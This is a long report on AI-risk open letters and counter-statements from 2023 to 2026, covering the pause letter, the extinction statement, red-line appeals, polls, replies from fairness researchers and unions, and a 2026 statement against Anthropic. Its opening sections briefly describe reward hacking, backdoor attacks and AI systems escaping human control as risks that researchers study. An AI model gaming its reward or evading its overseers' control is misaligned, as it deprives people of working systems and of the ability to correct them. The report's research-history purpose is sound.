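# Open letters and red-line appeals on AI addressed to both present-harm and catastrophic-risk circles, 2023–2025

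## The two camps and the statements that addressed both

Between March 2023 and October 2025, research institutes, campaign groups and employees of AI companies published a series of open letters about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The letters ask for different things, but most mention two kinds of danger: harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and disinformation, and disasters that more capable systems might cause later, up to human extinction. Mostly separate groups of researchers had studied these dangers for years, and by 2023 many on each side distrusted the other. Anyone drafting a cross-camp statement, meaning a public text that seeks signatures from both sides whether or not it gets them, was writing for readers who disagreed about what the problem was.

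### What each camp studies

The present-harm camp consists of researchers and groups who give priority to harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and disinformation. A typical example might be a person whom an automated system turns down for a job or a loan, for reasons that track race, and who has no way to appeal. Academics usually call this camp AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its members tend to see a biased hiring tool as the product of an unequal society, because the tool is trained on that society's records and repeats its inequalities at scale. They therefore ask for regulation, audits and a say for the people affected, as well as better code.

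The camp's main meeting places are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both running since 2018.

The catastrophic-risk camp prioritizes severe future harms such as engineered pandemics, loss of control or human extinction. Its first example would probably be an AI system that pursues an unintended goal and can no longer be switched off. Academics usually call the field AI safety. In Roytburg and Miller's history of it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than humans could turn out wonderfully or catastrophically, so research on controlling it had to come first. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky went further, arguing that any such machine built with present methods would escape control and cause extinction. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues treated the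 worry as an engineering matter in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper set out five research problems, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and how to supervise systems whose work humans cannot easily check. Many people in the camp came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats preventing extinction as a moral priority.

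The catastrophic-risk camp works within the mainstream of the field and inside the companies that build AI systems, but it has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) therefore had to assemble a collection of its papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, partly from the websites of 35 organisations and individual researchers. Their list includes small non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. Much of the camp's work circulates only as preprints and blog posts. Its peer-reviewed work appears mostly at the large machine-learning and language-processing conferences, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 2.5% of those papers came from the ethics conferences,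 which are the present-harm camp's own venues.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the vocabulary of 3,555 papers from the two sides. Racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and the lack of recourse against a decision appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers. Catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers, along with more technical topics such as backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. Some of this contrast comes from how they built the collections. They counted everything published by FAccT and AIES as "ethics", and their safety list included general research labs such as Google Research and Meta, so part of the "safety" vocabulary is probably just the vocabulary of machine learning. The comparison also found that both sides worry that nobody can see why an AI system does what it does, though ethics researchers mostly want an explanation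 that the person affected can use, while safety researchers want to look inside the model to monitor and control it.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay that tries to calm the quarrel, suggests that the two camps differ mainly in how likely they think it is that AI will get out of control. People in the catastrophic-risk camp generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that humans cannot control. People in the present-harm camp think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. Each camp's estimate shapes its views on how urgent the matter is, where the money should go, what regulation is proportionate, and whether people who talk about rogue machines are sincere or, as many in the present-harm camp have argued, are drawing attention away from people whom AI is hurting now.

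### How far the labels hold

The labels are simplifications, and people object to most of the common ones. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reviews them. "Near-term" makes people who study discrimination sound short-sighted, and discrimination will persist for a long time anyway. "Ethics" is misleading because some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. "Safety", if it refers only to extinction, implies that a biased system is safe for the people it discriminates against. The subject was sensitive enough that the essay's authors withheld some of their references and thanked nobody by name for comments.

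Many people fit neither stereotype. Someone can believe that AI will soon do most office work and still find extinction far-fetched. Others belong to both camps. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the two researchers who compared the vocabularies, has published on algorithmic injustice and also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers across the whole area. It sorted them into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work instead of two camps, because some disciplines fell outside the two-way split. Most respondents came through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a recent body whose meetings draw people from both sides.

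Still, Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other.

### What an open letter can do

Open letters have no legal force, so their organisers hope for other effects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, was unusually frank about its aim. Above its 2023 statement, it wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. A thousand scientists may each have the same worry and suppose that hardly anyone shares it. Once they have all signed the same public letter, each knows that the others share the worry and that the others know this too. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, used the same phrase in its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*.

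The Center for AI Safety gave a second reason, that people found such concerns hard to voice. A scientist who signs with several hundred others is less exposed than one who speaks up alone. A letter can also protect companies. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who signed an early letter calling for a pause in AI development, told Struckman and Kupiec (2023) that it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". They interviewed him for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed 143 of the letter's early signers, got 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people.

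Letters can also put a subject on the agenda. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, did not expect a pause but saw no other way to get as much attention from the press and regulators. In February 2024 The Elders, a group of former political leaders and other public figures, joined the Future of Life Institute in a letter that listed ungoverned AI with the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons as an issue for world leaders.

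Some letters made specific demands. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which Reiner and Perilli signed, asked AI labs to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), the institute and Encode Justice, a youth movement with nearly 900 members, asked the US Congress for a licensing regime. Current and former employees of AI companies used *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to ask those companies to let staff criticise them in public. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) sought an international agreement with a deadline.

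These purposes can conflict. An organiser who wants to show how many people share a worry wants a text that almost nobody has a reason to refuse, but a demand precise enough for a government to act on gives readers more to object to.

### What a signature shows

A person can sign an open letter while disagreeing with most of it, as Struckman and Kupiec's interviews with signers of the pause letter show. The computer scientist Benjamin Rosman told them, "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this"; he had weighed it up and found that on average it matched his views. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. The sample is small and self-selected, so we can't infer from it what share of signers had such reservations.

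The Future of Life Institute warned in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its explanations did not necessarily reflect the signers' views. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* attached a similar note to their own explanations.

A statement's layout determines what its signers can fairly be held to. The operative text is the demand or claim that signers endorse, and the preamble is the introductory text that gives the reasons. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has its preamble under the heading "Context" and its operative text under "Statement". The extinction warning of 2023 has a similar layout, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the warning's preamble was more than twice as long as the 22-word sentence that people signed. The pause letter mixes reasons and demand over several paragraphs, which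 makes it much harder to say what any one signer committed to.

### Terms in the demands

A red line, in this debate, is a prohibition without exceptions on some use or behaviour of AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives mass surveillance in public spaces as an example of a forbidden use. People may not deploy a system for that purpose, even if it is capable of it. A forbidden behaviour is something the system itself must never do, whatever its user asks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Bans on uses bind the people who deploy and operate a system, while bans on behaviours bind its developers, who would have to show in advance that the system will not cross the line. The post concedes that developers probably cannot show this for many current language models.

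The preamble of the *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, republished as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses "most" instead of "essentially all", a threshold that developers would reach sooner.

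Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term covers different models every few months.

### The statements in order

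The main statements of the period were these:

| Date | Statement | Organiser | Addressee | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Future of Life Institute | All AI labs; governments if the labs do not act | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 30 May 2023 | *Statement on AI Risk* | Center for AI Safety | None named | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
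| 25 October 2023 | *AI Licensing for a Better Future* | Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute | Eight members of the US Congress | Tiered federal licensing of AI |
| 14 February 2024 | Letter on long-view leadership | The Elders and the Future of Life Institute | World leaders | Act on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI |
| 4 June 2024 | *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Current and former AI company employees | Advanced AI companies | Four principles to protect staff who raise concerns about risk |
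| 22 September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, Center for Human-Compatible AI | Governments | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
| 22 October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Future of Life Institute | None named | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

The Future of Life Institute's own index of letters lists the last of these under 22 September 2025, a month before the public launch. Critics of the appeals also issued several counter-statements in 2023. A counter-statement is a public text that a group issues in reply to an appeal or summit centred on extinction or frontier risk.

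### Two questions and the evidence for them

How did the drafters use wording to widen support, and did AI ethics scholars sign?

Answering the second question requires counting AI ethics scholars. For distinguishing the two camps, an AI ethics scholar is a researcher whose published work is mainly on fairness, accountability, transparency, rights or the social effects of AI, whatever their job title. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety listed "ethicists" among the signers, but that term also includes moral philosophers who write about the far future.

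The best evidence for the wording is the texts themselves, read with attention to what is in the preamble and what is in the operative text. The public lists show who signed, and the names are fairly reliable where organisers checked them, as the Center for AI Safety did by email or personal contact. But the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* started with a little over 200 prominent individuals and later passed 300, so a name listed today may have been missing at the launch. A name's absence is even harder to interpret, since a scholar may have refused, never received an invitation, or not noticed the statement.

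Reasons for signing or refusing have to come from other sources, such as interviews with signers, the explanations that some refusers published, and the counter-statements. Scientific papers co-written by people from both camps offer a further check, because writing a paper together takes months, much longer than signing a statement.

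## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, though most people first saw it on 28 March. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote it, consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signers learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

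### What the pause letter asked for

The pause letter called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and for a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Only a few companies could train such systems, so the demand applied only to them. Other AI research and the use of all products already on the market could continue.

It isn't obvious how to measure the power of a language model. In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring it by the amount of computation in a training run and applying the pause above some threshold, but did not propose a number.

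During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditors, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute also wanted developers and policymakers to work on seven longer-term measures:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
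- provenance and watermarking systems, which mark AI-made material so that people can tell it from the real thing, and which help to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

Commenting on *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Cecil Burrow guessed that the measures would take six years, not six months. The institute conceded in its FAQ that they would take longer than the pause, but hoped the pause would help build the political will for them. Andrew Sepielli, another commenter, worried that only the more responsible developers would heed such a letter, which might give the lead to those who ignored it. The institute answered this kind of objection by saying that six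 months is too short for anyone to catch up. That may be right for a pause of exactly six months, but the letter asked for "at least" six, and Sepielli's objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts.

### Present harms in the pause letter

The letter contains four questions. The first two are about propaganda and the automation of jobs, which the present-harm camp also studies. The third is whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the fourth is whether to risk losing control of civilization. People in either camp could endorse the next line, that unelected tech leaders must not make these decisions.

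The letter still focuses mostly on fear of powerful machines. Its main reason for the pause is a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody can understand or control. The body of the letter does not mention discrimination, bias or surveillance. It lists eight qualities that developers should work on in today's systems, from accuracy to loyalty, but does not include fairness.

The letter's notes do cite work from the present-harm camp. To support its opening claim that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity", the institute cited twelve works, beginning with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued against building ever larger language models without considering the risks. The paper comes first only because the list is alphabetical, and more than half of the twelve works come from the catastrophic-risk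 camp. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, Bender complained that the letter misused the paper and that the risks it described were "never" about AI being too powerful. She and her co-authors soon published a reply.

Gebru pointed to a problem with the demand for a pause. It covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, while her complaints concerned systems that already existed: the badly paid workers in Africa whom the work had traumatised, and the theft of data. A lab could have complied fully with the pause without changing anything for those workers. Some of the letter's longer-term measures, such as liability and auditing, might have helped people harmed by existing systems, but they were secondary to the pause, which gave the letter its title.

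In the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute denied being unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to labour, weapons and environmental degradation, and said that work on these did not exclude work on future dangers. The institute could have included this list in the letter, which more than 1,500 professors had signed by the time the FAQ was published.

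### The false signatures

The letter also drew fake signatures after someone shared it on social media before the press embargo ended. Vice reported impersonations of Xi Jinping, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. The Altman signature was the most confusing because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop work.

Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, had confirmed the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake. Aguirre said the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared after the embargo, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared near the top of the list.

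The Future of Life Institute then stopped displaying new signatures but kept collecting them while it caught up on verification. It told Vice that it had verified the notable signers through direct communication, and in its FAQ it vouched for the names "on top of the list". The prominent names are therefore more reliable than the total, which the institute put at 27,565 on 5 May.

### The one-sentence statement

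The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The 22-word statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, it sets no deadline and does not tell any company or government what to do.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that this was deliberate, because a short text could unite experts who disagreed about which risks were worst or what to do about them (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The Center did not want to dilute the message with "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". He also wanted to correct the impression that only "a handful of doomers" worried about extinction, and called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. Both remarks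 fit the Center's published aim of creating common knowledge.

The Center first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely. Some employees at several major labs then saw it and signed. It had more than 350 signatures at launch.

### Who signed which

The most striking difference was in support from the leaders of AI companies. Nobody from OpenAI had signed the pause letter when Vice reported on it, and the few signers from Google DeepMind included research scientists but not its chief executive. The extinction statement was signed by three chief executives: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Gates also signed it. His and Altman's signatures on the pause letter had been forged.

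Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the best-known names on the pause letter, were missing from the extinction statement, as Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. Nobody from Meta had signed by then either, though the Center for AI Safety now lists two Meta employees. Many people signed both texts, including Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. People from outside technology also signed the extinction statement, including the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

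Altman objected that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked that the 22-word extinction statement was hardly more nuanced, but did drop the pause, and suspected that company leaders liked a text that made their technology sound powerful without limiting them. This seems at least partly right, since a pause would have stopped their next training runs, while the statement required nothing of them. But Roose reported that Altman also supported government licences for makers of the largest models, and that a week earlier Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

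### Why neither united the camps

The extinction statement proposed no policy, which left less to disagree with but offered the present-harm camp nothing. The Center for AI Safety's preamble mentions "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", but the sentence that people signed names only extinction, a risk that most of the present-harm camp considers negligible. The pause letter had at least offered them some useful measures in return for signing a text about digital minds.

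Bender told Vice that the new statement made the technology look more powerful than it is and took attention away from "the actual harms being done, now". These included biases reproduced at scale, exploitative labour practices and surveillance at borders. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why companies kept releasing and improving a technology they found so frightening. That question applies much more to the executives who signed than to the academics, who were not releasing anything. Meyer objected more narrowly to the wording, arguing that a harm can be "societal-scale" without threatening extinction. Social media, for instance, had damaged mental health and social bonds, and AI might do something similar.

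There were exceptions. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, signed the pause letter, and Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement. But neither text included one of the present-harm camp's own demands.

### What the public thought

Ordinary Americans were more receptive. YouGov (2023), a polling firm, asked 20,810 US adults on 3 April about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter about "profound risks to society and humanity". That might have pushed people towards agreeing, so a few days later YouGov tried three wordings on a new sample. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, ran a poll with a more neutral question later in April and polled people on the extinction statement in June.

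| Poll in 2023 | US sample | What respondents read | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 adults | Over 1,000 technology leaders want a pause, with their fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | 1,000 adult citizens, split between three wordings | A plain question about a pause | 57% | 22% |
| | | The wording of 3 April | 61% | 19% |
| | | The same, plus the critics' arguments | 60% | 20% |
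| Rethink Priorities, April | 2,444 adults | "Some" technology leaders want a pause; others disagree | 51% | 25% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June | 2,407 adults | The extinction statement: agree or disagree? | 59% | 26% |
| | | The extinction statement: support or oppose? | 58% | 22% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but with only about 330 people in each group, it could not have detected a difference of three or four points. The fall from 69% to 61% on identical wording is larger, and may reflect fading news coverage or different preceding questions. Rethink Priorities attributed its lower figure to neutral framing. It also recorded 20% of people as neutral, some of whom might have leaned towards a pause if forced to choose. Still, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least about two to one in every version.

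For the June poll, Rethink Priorities recruited 2,503 people through Prolific, an online pool of research participants, and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered and passed its attention checks. It adjusted the results to match the adult population by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. Respondents rated their agreement with the Center's sentence and their support for it, in random order. Rethink Priorities warned that agreeing with the sentence might not mean supporting any particular policy. It also asked respondents for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was about 15%, and the most common was around 1%. So a fair number of people seem to have thought extinction unlikely but still worth treating as a priority.

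However, it was not on their minds much. In the same poll, 68% worried "only a little bit" or less about AI's negative effects in daily life. In April, 4% had picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, also reports that people broadly favour strong regulation but rank the issue low when comparing it with others.

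Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) also covers why people disagreed with the extinction statement. Of those who disagreed, 36% thought other priorities were more important, often climate change, and 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. The summary's list of reasons does not include the present-harm camp's main complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from what AI is already doing.

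### What followed

No pause took place. In September, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He had not expected the letter to stop them. Fortune (2023) had reported in July that Musk, a prominent signer, had launched an AI company, xAI.

According to the Future of Life Institute, UNESCO used the pause letter to press governments to make faster progress on its AI ethics principles, which are closer to the concerns of the present-harm camp. The letter also gave Pause AI its name. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, and Fortune (2026) reports that it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

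In June 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" across countries, as The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reported. Anthropic argued that without global coordination, companies and governments would have to make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure. The Future of Life Institute had similarly suggested in 2023 that the labs might want a pause but feared falling behind.

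### The statement on Anthropic, November 2026

Four of Anthropic's leaders signed the extinction statement, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records in its assessment of the company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center that had collected the signatures published a statement against the company.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control". The signers say that the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, although it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that suits it. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The Center's announcement, which Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’: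 MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, was more specific. It said that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signers from the catastrophic-risk camp include Tegmark and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, is listed next to Tegmark. He founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, also signed.

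People close to the present-harm camp also signed, including Rumman Chowdhury, who works on algorithmic accountability, and Simone Browne, a scholar of surveillance. Émile Torres, a fierce critic of longtermism who had little in common with the Center beforehand, signed too. Tribe, McKibben and several others had signed the extinction statement alongside Anthropic's leaders three years earlier.

"People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," Hendrycks said. The statement's wording helps explain how they could all sign. The warning about loss of control is Anthropic's, so signers don't have to believe it; they only have to think the company is acting against its own words. The other theme, concentrated power, worries people in both camps and many in neither. But like the 2023 extinction statement, this one proposes no law or safety measure, and sharing a distrust of one company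 does not amount to agreeing about AI.

In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said only that it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later, in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that the Center had led the effort and put the number of signers at more than 1,000. Between the two publications, the share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion.

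## Counter-statements by fairness researchers, unions and civil society in 2023

Between March and November 2023, fairness researchers, computing professionals, unions and campaign groups issued at least seven collective texts in response to the pause letter, the extinction statement, a draft European law and a British government summit on AI. The texts disagreed about a good deal, including whether talk of extinction was a distraction from the harm AI does now. One group of signers flatly denied that AI threatens humanity. Others left that open and argued about what governments should deal with first, or about whom governments included in the discussions.

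### Replies to the pause letter

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published the first reply on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The Future of Life Institute had cited their paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in its call for a pause. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports the harms they considered most pressing: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" to profit a few companies, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

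Some researchers whose work the pause letter cited agreed with parts of it. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their support for watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about "imagined" digital minds overshadowed such measures. Calling those minds "imagined" was the closest they came to denying the catastrophic risk. Their main objection was that a warning about what machines might do leaves out the people responsible, since the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

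This also explains why a pause did not appeal to the four researchers. The Future of Life Institute had argued that the race should slow down and that society needed time to adapt. The researchers answered that the race was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They said that companies were choosing it for profit and that the public should not have to adjust to the priorities of "a few privileged individuals". That criticism fits the pause better than the letter's longer-term measures, which would have limited what the companies could do.

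Other researchers whom the Future of Life Institute had cited also objected, for different reasons. Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She added that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut argued, PC Gamer reports, that AI could worsen one existential risk, climate change, without reaching human-level intelligence.

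On 3 April the research institute Data & Society backed the DAIR reply in *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023). The institute wanted the government to pass rules protecting people's rights from existing systems and did not trust the industry to regulate itself.

Later in April, Gebru and her DAIR colleague Alex Hanna helped lead a more detailed text, a policy brief on the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers were then negotiating. The other leaders included Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation. More than 50 institutions and individuals signed the brief. It was a response to the draft law rather than the pause letter, but it shows what some of the letter's critics wanted instead.

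It concerned general-purpose AI, meaning models with many different uses. The signers feared that the Act would exempt these models and regulate only the products that other companies build on them. According to the AI Now Institute, they argued that a model's flaws carry over into a wide range of products, whose makers often lack the access and resources to correct them. For example, a small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model probably cannot inspect the model's training data or retrain it. The signers therefore wanted the original developers to be responsible for their data and design choices, and wanted to stop them from using a standard legal disclaimer to shift all responsibility to the companies that use their models. They asked for a definition that covered more than chatbots, and warned that compliance could become "a superficial checkbox exercise" if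 companies only had to pass a few narrow tests.

None of these arguments depends on whether AI could cause extinction. Like the pause letter, the brief would put obligations on model developers before anyone builds a product. The brief's obligations would be permanent and would apply to models already on the market, which the pause letter did not cover.

### Replies to the extinction statement

In June, a few weeks after the extinction statement, the FAccT conference met in Chicago and published a *Statement on AI Harms and Policy*. VentureBeat reported more than 150 signers at that point, including Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both advised the White House on AI. The list later grew to more than 250.

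In the one-paragraph statement, the signers welcome "the growing calls" to develop AI in the public interest and point out that their own research "long anticipated harmful impacts of AI systems of all levels of complexity and capability". Their examples include biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare. They write that researchers already know a good deal about how to design, audit or resist AI systems, and that policymakers should make full use of this knowledge. They do not mention extinction or a pause, or accuse anyone of hype.

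That restraint probably explains who was willing to sign. FAccT's listed signatories include Gebru, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation, all prominent in the present-harm camp. They also include Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, who have all warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had signed the extinction statement, also signed this one. The conference's five-member executive committee, which issued the text, included Seth Lazar, who had signed the pause letter.

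Someone who fears loss of control over AI can easily agree with the FAccT statement that policymakers should use what fairness researchers have learned. But the signers asked for no particular law or safeguard, so a government could agree with the whole statement and do nothing. The extinction statement has the same weakness. The list of FAccT signers also gives no dates, so readers cannot tell who signed during the conference and who signed later.

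BCS, Britain's chartered professional body for computing, began collecting signatures for a blunter reply on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. Fortune dates its publication to 18 July. The three-sentence letter opens with "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". In the same sentence, the signers predict that AI will do a great deal of good, provided that people choose well how to build it and what to use it for. They propose that Britain lead the world in professional standards for AI work, with a code of conduct and properly funded regulation.

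This was the only one of the seven texts to deny the catastrophic risk outright, and it contains no argument for the denial. Richard Carter, a signer who founded a cybersecurity company, gave one in the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, calling the threat "too far-fetched" because "we're just not in any kind of a position" where it was feasible. That may have been true of the systems of 2023, but many signers of the extinction statement were worried about later ones.

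The BCS letter also should not be counted as a statement of the present-harm camp. Its signers do not mention discrimination, surveillance or exploited workers. A few of them, including Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo of the University of Oxford, study the ethics of technology. Most of the others on the partial list in BCS's *The future of AI* come from IT businesses, computer science departments and BCS's own committees. The letter had 1,374 signers on 14 July. BCS has around 70,000 members, so fewer than 2% of them could have signed by then.

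BCS and the April brief took nearly opposite positions on regulation. BCS supported rules for "the use of AI, not the technology itself", whereas the brief mainly argued that rules for use come too late. In the hiring example, BCS's approach would lead a regulator to investigate the firm using the hiring tool, while the brief's approach would also cover the company that developed the model. BCS placed more trust in people. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI under internationally recognised standards. BCS had also rejected the pause as unrealistic.

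These signers could deny the existential threat and still support regulation. Hema Purohit, who leads on digital health for BCS, told the BBC that she signed partly because she wanted rules on testing and governance.

### Replies to the Bletchley summit

By the autumn the argument had shifted to the AI Safety Summit, to which the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had invited governments, AI companies and some researchers. The summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, with frontier AI as its main subject. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter that called the summit "a missed opportunity". The TUC, a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group.

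The signers described the summit as "a closed door event", too concerned with "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. They gave examples of people AI was already hurting, such as a worker fired by an algorithm or a loan applicant treated unfairly because of their postcode. They also mentioned biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and the artists and small businesses that big technology companies were squeezing out. They wanted the communities most exposed to these harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work that followed, but they did not ask for a law.

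The letter disputes the priority of catastrophic risk more than its existence. The signers use the dismissive words "speculation" and "remote" and put "existential risks" in quotation marks. But they also write that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which accepts that there will be future risks. Some signers were harsher when they spoke for themselves. Andrew Pakes, deputy general secretary of the Prospect union, said in Davenport's *Andrew Pakes of Prospect union* that "apocalyptic visions" were a convenient way to overlook everyday AI. He accused the government of a "deliberate strategy" to ignore the nature of work.

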